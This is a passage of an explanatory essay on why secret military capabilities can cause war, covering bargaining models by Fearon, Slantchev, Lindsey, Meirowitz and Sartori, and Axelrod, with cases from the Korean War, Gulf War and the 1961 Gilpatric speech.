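Debs offers another reason why rational enemies may both expect to succeed: they can be optimistic about different things. In his model, the stronger state makes a harsh demand because it hopes its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weaker state refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and expects that the stronger state may then tire of the war. Each state knows better than its opponent whether it has the weakness the other is hoping for. The stronger state's willingness to begin a war does not show whether it will persist, so the weaker state may still hope to outlast it. Debs applies the model to the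 Pacific War of 1941–45.

### Disagreement without secrets

In all these models, disagreement comes from private information. The models rely on what economists call the common prior assumption, that people who have seen the same evidence should reach the same estimate. Fearon accepts this assumption as part of a strict definition of rationality. If two general staffs read identical files and still disagree about how a war would go, he attributes this to the limits of human reasoning in a complex world.

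In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model states that can hold different beliefs about their chances even when neither is hiding anything. War is a series of battles, and each result is evidence that both sides can see. As the fighting goes on, the two sides' estimates converge until they are close enough for a settlement.

*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2006) took up the point in the same journal, and Smith and Stam replied. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 article then extended their no-war result to some cases in which states start from different beliefs or process information badly. They accept that bad enough reasoning would allow wars of mutual optimism even under their rules.

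States seem most likely to start with different beliefs about weapons that nobody has used in war, because they have little shared experience to judge them by. If Smith and Stam are right, a state could open all its files on such a weapon and still fail to convince its rival, which might see the same test results and expect the weapon to fail in battle. Disclosure would then reduce the danger of war less than simpler bargaining models imply.

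### What statistical tests can measure

If uncertainty about strength causes war, war should be more common where uncertainty is greater. Researchers can't observe that uncertainty directly, so they look for something that should correlate with it.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combined statistical evidence with a model in which one state makes a single offer. He concluded that gaps in information are greatest when two states are nearly equal in power, and that this makes militarised disputes more likely. Militarised disputes are confrontations involving threats or uses of force, and most stop short of war.

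Equality between states is a poor measure of uncertainty in the cases above, in which one side was supposed to be far stronger. Debs lists other such cases, among them the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939, the war between the United States and Japan in 1941, and the American wars with Iraq that followed the crises of 1990 and 2003. In each pair the stronger state had at least three times the capabilities of the weaker, and in one case 77 times. If uncertainty were measured by how equal two states are, these pairs would score low.

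Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, also consider measures of this kind imprecise. They argue that uncertainty makes states more cautious on average. Their approach accounts for third parties, since a government considering war must also consider who else might join. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises the finding as states opting out of war when the outcome is uncertain, a stronger claim than the average tendency Bas and Schub describe.

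In another 2016 study, Bas and Schub found that secret alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict. This test comes closer than the others to measuring a secret capability advantage, because an unknown ally is a hidden source of strength. But an ally can leak the agreement or fail to honour it, so the finding may not apply to secret weapons.

The two results from Bas and Schub are compatible, because leaders can be cautious about an uncertainty only if they know about it. A rival that has never heard of a secret alliance or weapon may be quite sure of the odds but wrong.

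Schub's *Are You Certain?* draws a similar distinction, arguing that certainty favours peace when the evidence warrants it but not when leaders are surer than they should be. Schub used declassified documents from Cold War crises involving the United States to measure how certain American officials were about their opponents' military characteristics. He finds that unwarranted certainty is most likely when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience. The danger from a well-hidden weapon lies in this unwarranted certainty, and a study that only tests whether uncertain states fight more often will not detect it.

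Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if war results from what leaders do not know about each other, its causes are hard to measure in advance. Leaders would usually also see any factor that researchers could easily measure, and allow for it in bargaining. What tips a crisis into war therefore ends up in the error term, the part of a statistical model that its variables do not explain. Archives ease this problem because historians can later read what a rival could not. But archives reveal only the secrets that somebody recorded and later released, so any dataset will miss secret weapons that never came to light.

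### When the holder overrates its own weapon

A state with a secret weapon may also overestimate how good the weapon is. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a long record of such errors in American procurement. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that its backers called revolutionary, then cancelled it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. An Air Force secretary thought the airborne laser, a missile-killing weapon carried on a converted 747, might belong in a class with the atomic bomb. The programme was shelved in 2011.

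Software can also mislead its developers. In a test connected with Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone and satellite images with AI, a system trained to spot missiles from one angle was right only about a quarter of the time when shown them from another. It reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

Even a weapon that works may give a shorter lead than its owner expects. In the early 1970s the United States began fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and officials assumed nobody would match this for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. The article calls the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage the "fallacy of the last move".

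Some of the optimism is insincere, because a programme manager who admits doubts may lose funding. Most of the article's examples are also disappointments, and it accepts that people tend to underrate new technologies in the long run. Early critics of GPS, for example, doubted whether it would work or whether anyone needed it, and the American armed forces now worry about depending on it too much. Drawing on Johnson's later work, the article adds that some overconfidence helps people persist through early failures.

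The evidence comes from publicly known programmes, but there is reason to expect secret ones to do worse. The article recommends independent technical reviews and teams assigned to find faults, but secrecy limits how many people can do that work. A rival's reaction also cannot expose a flaw if the rival does not know the weapon exists.

False optimism about a secret weapon can rule out a settlement that the weapon's real advantage would have allowed. Suppose the holder believes its weapon has raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, when the true figure is 0.6. The rival does not know about the weapon and still puts the holder's chance at 0.5. War would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the stakes, so the rival would concede a share of up to 0.6 to avoid it. If the holder judged its weapon correctly, it would accept any share above 0.5, and the two could make a deal. Because it overrates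 the weapon, it insists on at least 0.7, and no deal is possible.

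## Why a strong state may hide its strength even when it could prove it

In Fearon's account, a strong state ends up fighting because it cannot credibly show its strength. If it could, it would do so and get better terms. A Confederate army did this at Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862, during the American Civil War. About 4,000 Confederate soldiers had attacked a Union garrison of some 1,200 and lost. Two days later an army of about 24,000 arrived and demanded the garrison's surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already heard several such threats, and he replied that he would not give up "without absolutely knowing" that he could not resist. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count their guns, and he surrendered.

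*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses the episode to show that proof of strength can be both easy to give and convincing. Another of its examples is the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, where the British let the French commander talk to captured officers from the force that had failed to rescue him. Yet many states that could give such proof don't.

Because the Confederates had surrounded Wilder, knowing where their guns stood did not help him fight them. A rival with more time and more room might respond to what it learned by arming, moving its troops or finding a countermeasure. A strong state that expects this has a reason to keep its strength secret.

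### A rival that would arm if it knew

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, adds one step to the usual bargaining game. The holder makes a final demand. If the rival refuses, war follows, but the rival first decides whether to arm further, at a cost of k2. A strong holder wins with probability sn if the rival does not arm and sa if it does. A weak holder, which has no hidden advantage, wins with probability wn or wa. Arming is worth its price only against a strong holder, so

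wn − wa < k2 < sn − sa.

Let q be the rival's belief, when it makes this decision, that the holder is strong. Arming cuts the holder's chance of winning by sn − sa if the holder is strong and by wn − wa if it is weak. The rival therefore arms when

q(sn − sa) + (1 − q)(wn − wa) > k2.

Solving for q gives the threshold belief

qa = [k2 − (wn − wa)] / [(sn − sa) − (wn − wa)].

Suppose a weak holder wins 40% of the time against an unprepared rival and 35% of the time against one that has armed, while a strong holder wins 80% and 55% of the time. If arming costs the rival 0.1 of the stakes, the rival will arm only if it thinks the probability that the holder is strong is above (0.1 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.25. A strong holder that keeps the rival's estimate below 0.25 will therefore have an 80% chance of winning any war, instead of 55%.

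But a large demand reveals the holder's strength. Suppose war also reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A rival convinced that the holder is strong would concede up to 0.75, because otherwise it must pay to arm and then fight a war it will probably lose. A rival that sees a one-in-four chance that the holder is strong would concede up to 0.6. A weak holder asks for 0.6. A strong one can ask for 0.75, but the rival refuses half the time, and war against a prepared rival gives the strong holder only 0.45. On average the strong holder gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.6, no more than it would get by asking for 0.6.

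A strong state therefore sometimes imitates a weak one by making a modest demand. If the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state does this one third of the time. It cannot do so every time, because a modest demand would then leave the rival still thinking that strength and weakness were equally likely, and the rival would arm if it refused the demand.

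At these costs, a strong holder that imitates a weak one avoids war, because the rival always accepts the modest demand. War comes only when a strong holder reveals its strength. This changes when the costs of war are low relative to the stakes. If war costs each side only 0.02, the modest demand brings the holder 0.52, while a strong holder could expect 0.53 from fighting even a fully armed rival. It will then make the modest demand only if there is some chance that the rival will refuse and enter the war unprepared, which would be worth 0.78 to the holder. With the chances of winning used here, strong holders begin to lure rivals into war this way once the combined costs of war fall to 0.05 or less.

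Counterintuitively, Slantchev finds that the more a strong holder gains from catching its rival unprepared, the less often it feigns weakness. The rival has more to fear, so it arms on slighter suspicion. If sn rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. Feints become more common when arming is expensive, and at k2 = 0.15 the threshold is 0.5.

Slantchev assumes in this model that arming helps the rival, but he also works through a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. In that version, a rival that thinks the holder is strong fights harder, so the holder does worse. He names this after Sun Tzu, who advised generals to pretend to be weak so that the enemy grows arrogant.

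### China's entry into Korea, 1950

Slantchev built the model to explain a puzzle from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces had beaten the North Korean army and were deciding whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify the country. China wanted to stop them, but officials in Washington saw few of the preparations they expected from a state about to fight the United States. China had not readied Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, and it had sent its warnings through a diplomatic channel the Americans distrusted. It had also said that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if the Americans stayed behind.

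By late November China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers hid by day. If they had to march in daylight, every man froze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. General Douglas MacArthur began what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counterattack shattered it.

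The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, found it hard to explain why China hid its entry into the Korean War. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, entering early and conspicuously might have persuaded them to stop. Slantchev answers that a visible army might have deterred the Americans, but if deterrence failed, their aircraft could have destroyed much of that army before it fought, and Washington might have sent more troops. China accepted a lower chance of preventing war with the Americans in return for a better chance of success if war came. Its offer to let South Korean troops cross the 38th parallel fits the modest demand in Slantchev's model.

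It is less clear how far Chinese concealment caused the American mistake. The U.S. Army's history of the war puts more than 400,000 Chinese troops in Manchuria, close to Korea, by mid-October. On 8 November the CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950) estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 were in North Korea. But according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, dismissed captured Chinese soldiers as a few experts or advisers, and "doctored the intelligence" so that the advance could continue. MacArthur's command might also have dismissed an open display of Chinese strength.

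Scholars also disagree about what China wanted. Some historians think its leaders were eager to fight, in which case they had no reason to warn anyone and their secrecy is easy to explain. Slantchev rejects that view, but he conceded in his 2009 draft of *Feigning Weakness* that by the time Mao had made up his mind, perhaps only open Soviet support could have deterred the United States. If so, hiding the army did little to reduce the chance of peace, and Korea is better evidence that secrecy helps a state fight than that it causes war.

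The same draft describes a danger that the formal model leaves out. Once the holder has tried to make its rival overconfident, it can no longer learn anything from the rival's confidence. In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, players reconsider when the other side is willing to play. A holder that has deceived its rival instead takes that willingness as a sign that the deception is working, even if the rival has good reasons of its own for confidence.

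Slantchev suggests that the logic extends to secret defensive alliances. A public alliance may deter an attacker, but it also lets the attacker see how much more it needs to prepare. He also thinks democracies may be at a disadvantage, since their open politics make it hard to hide a willingness to fight.

### A rival that would move its defences

In Lindsey's model, the rival knows how large the holder's forces are and how destructive a war would be, but not how good the holder's best plan is. The holder can attack by a direct route, whose prospects both sides understand, or by an indirect one that only the holder can judge. The rival can guard properly against only one of them.

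The holder's chance of winning depends on three numbers, p, a and b. If the holder attacks directly and the rival has guarded against the wrong plan, the holder's chance of winning is p. A correct defence multiplies the holder's chance by a, which is between 0 and 1. The value of the indirect plan relative to the direct one is b, which only the holder knows. The table shows the holder's chances when p = 0.4 and a = 0.5.

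| Holder's attack | Rival guards against the direct attack | Rival guards against the indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, any holder | ap = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
| Indirect, strong holder (b = 1/a = 2) | bp = 0.8 | abp = 0.4 |
| Indirect, middle holder (b = 1) | bp = 0.4 | abp = 0.2 |
| Indirect, weak holder (b = a = 0.5) | bp = 0.2 | abp = 0.1 |

Lindsey's example of a middle holder is the Allies before the invasion of France in 1944. They had secretly built floating harbours, which let them supply an army in Normandy without first capturing a port. That made Normandy a better target than Calais, but only as long as the Germans kept their stronger defences at Calais.

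In this model, the holder can prove what it has without spending anything, and the rival will believe it. If the holder does so, the two sides settle and split equally what they save by not fighting. The holder's share then equals its chance of winning against an informed rival, which is 0.4 if it is strong, 0.3 if it is in the middle and 0.2 if it is weak.

War can still happen. Suppose war costs each side 0.06, and the rival initially believes there is a 10% chance that the holder is strong, a 30% chance that it is middle and a 60% chance that it is weak. The rival does best to make an offer too small for any holder to accept, and then wait. A middle holder proves its position and settles. A strong holder always fights, and a weak one fights a third of the time. Once attacked, the rival thinks the attacker is twice as likely to be weak as strong, and it guards against the direct route with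 a probability of 70%.

A strong holder then wins 68% of the time, and its expected payoff after losses from fighting is 0.62, more than the 0.4 it would get by showing its plan. A weak holder wins 26% of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.2, the same as it would get by admitting its weakness. The overall risk of war is 30%.

The rival could avoid this risk by offering 0.34 at the start, which would satisfy any weak holder, even one certain of achieving surprise. Weak holders would all accept, so a strong holder could no longer be mistaken for one and could not expect surprise. It would therefore prove its strength and settle. But the rival would keep only about 0.65 on average with this offer, compared with 0.69 from waiting, so it prefers to take the risk.

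The weak holder fights because the rival overestimates it. When the rival guards against an indirect attack that a weak holder could not usefully make, it leaves the direct route open, and a holder too weak to win otherwise may attack. In the standard theory, overestimating an enemy is safe because it only leads to bigger concessions, but here it can also lead to a bad defence. Because weak holders also fight, the rival cannot treat an enemy's readiness for war as evidence of strength, which Fey and Ramsay's argument requires it to do.

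Lindsey's historical case of overestimation is the start of the Seven Years' War in Europe. In early 1756 the British feared a French invasion across the Channel. The French had dropped any plan to invade but kept pretending to prepare for it. Britain brought in 8,000 German troops to protect the English coast and kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel, leaving the Mediterranean island of Minorca with too few defenders. France took the island, and Britain declared war. Since the two were already fighting in North America, the case shows more clearly how an overestimate can spread a war than how it can start one.

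The Gulf War of 1991 is his example of underestimation. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and the Iraqis expected losses heavy enough to make the United States negotiate. The planners secretly chose a sweep through the desert to the west instead, with 3,000 to 5,000 expected casualties. They could easily have shown that it would work, since most of the satellite navigation receivers the troops used were commercial models and the Iraqis could have tested the ground by driving a few vehicles into the desert. But a warned Iraq would have moved its best troops, more than 80,000 of whom were along Kuwait's beaches. This explains well why the United States kept the plan secret, but it leaves open whether Saddam Hussein would have withdrawn if he had known about it.

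The model also has limits that matter for great powers. With the chances in the table, no war occurs once fighting would cost each side more than about 0.13 of the stakes, because the strong state then does better by proving its strength than by keeping even a good surprise. Lindsey finds that the risk of war is greatest when surprise is moderately valuable. If it is worth very little, states with a secret advantage prefer to reveal it and settle, and if it is worth a great deal, the rival is frightened enough to make a generous offer early.

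### Secrets that states create for themselves

Both models begin with a state that already has something to hide, whereas *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) begins with two states that know everything about each other and can invest in military capacity before they bargain. It finds that each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

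A simpler case, in which only one state can arm, shows why. Suppose it can secretly buy a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, at a price of 0.15. War costs each side 0.1, and the rival makes a final offer. If the rival were sure that the state had armed, it would offer 0.7, but the state could then skip the weapon, save the 0.15 and still collect 0.7. If the rival were sure that the state had not armed, it would offer 0.4, and the state could do better by arming and fighting, which would yield 0.7, or 0.55 after paying for the weapon. The rival therefore cannot remain certain either way.

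In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The state arms 60% of the time, which leaves the rival equally well off with a high or a low offer, and the rival makes the low offer half the time. War breaks out whenever the rival makes a low offer to an armed state, which happens 30% of the time. Neither side had a secret at the start, and with secrecy the state gets 0.55 on average, the same as it would get by arming openly.

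Meirowitz and Sartori offer this to explain why states spend heavily on military secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of strength. If states have an incentive to arm unpredictably, new secrets will replace the old ones. This weakens an argument that readers might draw from Fearon's doubts about hidden strength, that such secrets are accidents and that better intelligence or more openness would gradually remove them.

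### When proof costs more than it brings

The models disagree about what would happen if proof were free and fully convincing.

| Model | Effect of the rival's ignorance | Does free, convincing proof end the risk of war? |
|---|---|---|
| Slantchev | It fails to arm | Yes, by Lindsey's reckoning |
| Lindsey | It defends in the wrong way | No |
| Meirowitz and Sartori | It misjudges what to offer | Yes, if disclosure is perfect |

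Lindsey points out that if a strong holder in Slantchev's model could prove its strength while making its demand, it could ask for sa + c2 + k2, where c2 is the rival's cost of war, and the rival would accept. In the example with war costs of 0.1, the holder would get 0.75 with no risk, compared with 0.6 from feigning weakness. According to Lindsey, Meirowitz and Sartori also find that war disappears when states can reveal their capabilities perfectly.

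His claim about Slantchev's model is correct, but it depends on the model's rule that war can begin only after the rival has refused a demand. Suppose the holder could attack without making a demand. When war costs each side 0.02, the holder would get 0.67 by proving its strength and 0.78 by a surprise attack on an unprepared rival, so it would attack. When war costs each side 0.1, it would get 0.75 by proving its strength and 0.7 by attacking, so it would rather show its strength and settle.

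Whether a strong state does better to prove or hide a capability depends on how much of its value the capability loses once the rival knows about it. The weapon from the earlier sections gives its holder a 0.8 chance of winning while it remains secret, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a surprise attack is worth 0.7 to the holder. If the holder proves that it has the weapon and its chance of winning becomes v, the rival will concede at most v + 0.1, so proof is the better choice only if v is at least 0.6. A missile that works just as well after the rival has seen it leaves v at 0.8, and the holder can ask for 0.9. If the rival can completely cancel the capability, v returns to 0.5 and proof brings at most 0.6, so the holder does better to keep the capability secret and attack.

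In general, a holder that can strike by surprise gains from silence when

loss in its chance of winning once the rival knows > combined costs of war.

If a countermeasure would be expensive for the rival, the state with the secret capability can demand a concession for sparing the rival that expense. The loss from revealing the capability must then be larger by that amount to justify hiding it. If the state would get only part of the savings from avoiding war, a smaller loss is enough.

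The danger therefore comes mainly from what Green and Long call clandestine capabilities, which lose effectiveness when revealed and cannot deter anyone while they stay secret. States may also hide strength that would survive exposure, but having a way to prove it should reduce the risk of war.

The holder can also benefit from revealing the capability if its rival needs years to counter it, because it can win concessions and enjoy them in the meantime. But as Lindsey notes, a rival that gives in today may arm and reopen the dispute tomorrow. If the holder fears this, the problem becomes one of commitment. Wilder's surrender was final, which is another reason the Confederates lost nothing by showing him their guns.

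### Saving a surprise for the right moment

A state that keeps a capability secret still has to choose when to use it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) treats broken codes, double agents and new weapons as the same kind of resource. Using one may reveal it, so the state has to weigh the gain from using it now against the chance that a more important occasion will come later.

He illustrates this with a game in which a die sets the stakes of each event. A player who uses the resource on every throw wins $7 on average, while one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25. But waiting also costs money, and a player who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy is to hold the resource back until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

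Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this into a formula with two properties of the resource. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if its owner leaves it alone. If the owner acts whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, the resource is worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)],

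where s is the stakes at a given time, G(T) is the average gain when the owner acts, and w is the value today of a unit of gain a year from now.

Suppose a rival is unlikely to discover a weapon while it is unused (P = 0.8) but likely to discover it once it is used (S = 0.1), and w = 0.9. If the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the owner should act at 3 or more. In international politics, though, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for 16 or 32.

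A secret advantage is therefore least likely to appear in ordinary disputes, so a rival that judges its opponent by them may miss it. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be too confident in predicting what their opponents will do just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better means of observation might increase the scope for surprise. His model takes the stakes as given, but a state that uses a secret weapon by surprise in a crisis may raise them.

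Waiting is no longer worthwhile when the resource is likely to expire. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four unreported software flaws, and fixing any one of them might have stopped it from working, so its makers had good reason to use it soon. If persistence is only 10% and stealth is 5%, the best choice under the formula is to act at once, however small the stakes.

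## Why a secret weapon cannot deter, and how strength can be shown

A weapon kept secret for use in a later war cannot help prevent one. Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A military capability can do this only if the rival knows it exists, believes it works and expects the holder to use it.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula that deterrence equals capability multiplied by will and by the rival's belief in both. If any of these is zero, so is deterrence. A rival that has never heard of a weapon has no belief in it, so under this formula the weapon does not deter, however powerful it is.

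Take again a holder that is content with an old settlement giving it 0.75 of the stakes and its rival 0.25. The rival is thinking of seizing enough to raise its own share to 0.6. If the holder fights back, the rival can expect 0.4 from war with an ordinary state, but only 0.1 if the secret weapon exists and works. Let q be the rival's belief that it does, and u the rival's estimate of the chance that the holder will fight. On average the seizure brings the rival

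0.6 × (1 − u) + (0.4 − 0.3q) × u,

and it holds back only if this is less than 0.25. A rival that suspects nothing (q = 0) expects at least 0.4, so it goes ahead even if it is sure the holder will fight. If it is sure of a fight, it holds back once q passes one half. And even a rival that is certain about the weapon will go ahead unless it thinks the holder is more than 70% likely to fight.

In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but it has told nobody. A rogue American general then orders an attack. Dr. Strangelove complains that the whole point of the machine is lost "if you keep it a secret."

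Green and Long point out that the fictional machine did not need secrecy to work, so the Soviets could have announced it and lost nothing. A real clandestine capability may stop working once it is announced. But if its holder stays silent, rivals remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by," the real balance of power, as Green and Long put it in their later article.

### Ways of showing strength

The simplest method is to announce the capability without offering proof. This reveals little except that there is something to look for, but a state without the capability could make the same claim. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general hears about the Doomsday Machine and calls it "an obvious commie trick."

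Claims of strength sometimes work without proof. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. A CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* says that an agency paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The claim was plausible because the Soviets had tested an ICBM and launched the first satellite in 1957, and the Americans had no good way to check it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs, according to *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a JFK Library panel discussion. One panelist, the historian Timothy Naftali, said that Khrushchev's bluffing had encouraged the Americans to build more missiles, which made the real balance worse for him.

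A demonstration is harder to dismiss, but the rival may learn from it how to build a countermeasure. Demonstrations can also be faked. Naftali described a 1955 air show where Soviet bombers flew past Western military attachés, circled out of sight and flew past again, so the attachés kept counting the same aircraft.

The holder can brief the rival in private, which also lets the rival's leaders back down without public embarrassment. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, describes a lunch in July 1961 at which Nitze asked the Soviet ambassador to consider what would happen to Russia if 1,000, 7,000 or even 20,000 megatons fell on it. But a rival has as much reason to suspect a bluff in private as in public, and a private warning does nothing to reassure allies.

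Inspection is stronger proof because the rival's own people see the weapons, as when the Union commander counted the Confederate guns at Munfordville. But inspectors may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy or copy them.

A holder can also try to show what a capability does while hiding how it does it. Holmes suggests that a navy could reveal just enough about a missile to convince others that it can hit ships at a certain range, while keeping the technical data secret. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The rival then has a reason for caution but not the knowledge it needs to respond. But it also learns that the effect is possible, and so where to direct its research. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, sees a possible benefit in partial disclosure, since a rival that only partly understands a capability may spend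 heavily on defences against it.

### Accepting a handicap

A state may also be able to prove that it is strong without showing what makes it strong. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that it can do so by giving up some of its fighting power. The signal works if the sacrifice hurts a strong state less than a weak one.

In the earlier example, a holder with the secret weapon demands 0.9, and the rival has to refuse 60% of the time to deter bluffing. Now suppose the holder can give up an asset, such as a forward base, and that doing so lowers its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.78 if it has the weapon but from 0.5 to 0.3 if it does not. A holder with the weapon gives up the base and demands 0.88. A holder without the weapon that did the same would be much more likely to lose if war came, so the rival needs to refuse only about 41% of the time to deter bluffing. The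 expected result for a holder with the weapon rises slightly, from 0.78 to about 0.80.

The strong holder gains only slightly by giving up the base. If losing the base lowered its chance of winning to 0.75, its expected result would be about 0.77, and it would do better to keep the base.

Reich's full model has many degrees of strength. Stronger states accept larger handicaps, and the rival backs down more often when the handicap is larger. Some risk of war has to remain, because it stops weaker states from copying the signal. Slantchev's model of feigned weakness assumes the opposite, that a strong holder loses more than a weak one when its rival arms. Which model fits a secret weapon depends on whether the weapon can make up for the forces the holder gives up. If it works only alongside those forces, a handicap would hurt the strong holder most and could not serve as a signal.

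Reich's historical example is Abraham Lincoln's decision in July 1862 to delay the Emancipation Proclamation, which would free slaves in Confederate-held territory. Lincoln expected it to weaken the Confederacy. But Britain and France were considering intervening on the Confederate side, and his secretary of state warned that issuing it after recent defeats would look desperate. Lincoln waited for a victory, which came at Antietam. Reich reads the delay as a handicap that conveyed confidence. If so, it did not convince everyone. British newspapers still mocked the Proclamation as "Lincoln's last card", and two senior British ministers renewed their calls for action.

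### The Gilpatric speech

In October 1961 the United States made a disclosure that combined several of these methods. Since the late 1950s many Americans had believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs. According to Bird and Bird, the US Air Force forecast in 1960 that the Soviets would have about 200 by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. President Eisenhower could not rebut the alarm without exposing his most secret sources, among them the U-2 spy plane. Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, then showed that the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded this by February or March 1961.

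Khrushchev was then threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have given the East Germans control over Western access to West Berlin. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and Kennedy ordered more conventional forces to Europe. The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* attributes the speech to Kennedy's fear that Khrushchev might act before those forces arrived.

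Gilpatric spoke to a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October, while Khrushchev was holding a Communist Party congress in Moscow. The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* mention 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. Gilpatric claimed that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could by striking first. He was claiming a large second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate.

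He did not explain how he could compare the two arsenals. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes him as saying only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. The history site Weapons and Warfare adds that American officials gave NATO allies briefings with pictures, which Soviet intelligence was almost certain to learn about.

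Gilpatric offered the public no proof, but Khrushchev did not need any, because he knew how few missiles he had and could tell that the comparison was right. A state that correctly describes its rival's hidden weakness proves to the rival that it knows about it. The speech is an imperfect example of revealing a secret advantage, however, because Khrushchev already knew that he was behind and learned from it that the Americans knew too.

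There is little evidence that Gilpatric's speech deterred Khrushchev over Berlin. Khrushchev had publicly dropped his deadline for the treaty on 17 October, four days before the speech. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told the congress on 23 October that the threat "does not frighten us." The Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb at the end of the month, but Khrushchev had announced that test before the speech.

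Still, over the following year Khrushchev did not carry out his threat to sign the treaty. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), he complained in 1962 that the West was acting from "positions of strength" and would not give him what he wanted. That is consistent with deterrence, though he may have held back for other reasons.

The effect on allies is better documented. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the speech was also meant to persuade NATO governments to strengthen their conventional forces. He said it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

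### From Berlin to Cuba

Naftali argues that the speech pushed Khrushchev towards the Cuban missile crisis. Records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership committee, show that Khrushchev told his colleagues that war was now possible and that the Americans would play the same game of strength the Soviets had been playing. He could no longer frighten the United States with imaginary missiles, so in 1962 he put pressure on it around the world.

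The CIA study, written without access to those records, reached a similar view. It found that by autumn 1961 the Soviets could see that American leaders knew they were ahead and meant to publicise and increase their lead. A Soviet source whom the agency considered reliable reported that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to correct the imbalance within the year. He could not build enough ICBMs in that time, but he already had shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. The CIA put the Soviet force that spring at fewer than 50 launchers, against 110 to 125 American ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles. Forty launchers in Cuba would increase the number of strategic missiles that could hit the United States by more than half.

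Neither account separates the effect of the speech from that of the imbalance. The United States would have been ahead, and building more missiles, even if Gilpatric had not given the speech. The same Soviet source said that frustration over Germany and Berlin weighed most in Khrushchev's decision, so holding firm over Berlin may have helped to move the confrontation to Cuba. The CIA also listed protecting Cuba and answering the Chinese challenge to Soviet leadership among his motives.

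Khrushchev believed the United States was strong but doubted that Kennedy would use that strength, and a list of American bombers could not have settled that doubt in 1961. Kennedy had held back American forces when the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed in April of that year, and had accepted the Berlin Wall. The CIA believed that the Soviets had weighed the military balance long before the crisis of October 1962, and spent the crisis trying to judge whether the United States would act. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles when he became convinced that an attack on Cuba was imminent.

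Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. A private message would have spared him a public challenge during his party congress, and might have given him less need to recover his position. But it would not have helped Gilpatric with the allies, and Khrushchev would still have been far behind in missiles.

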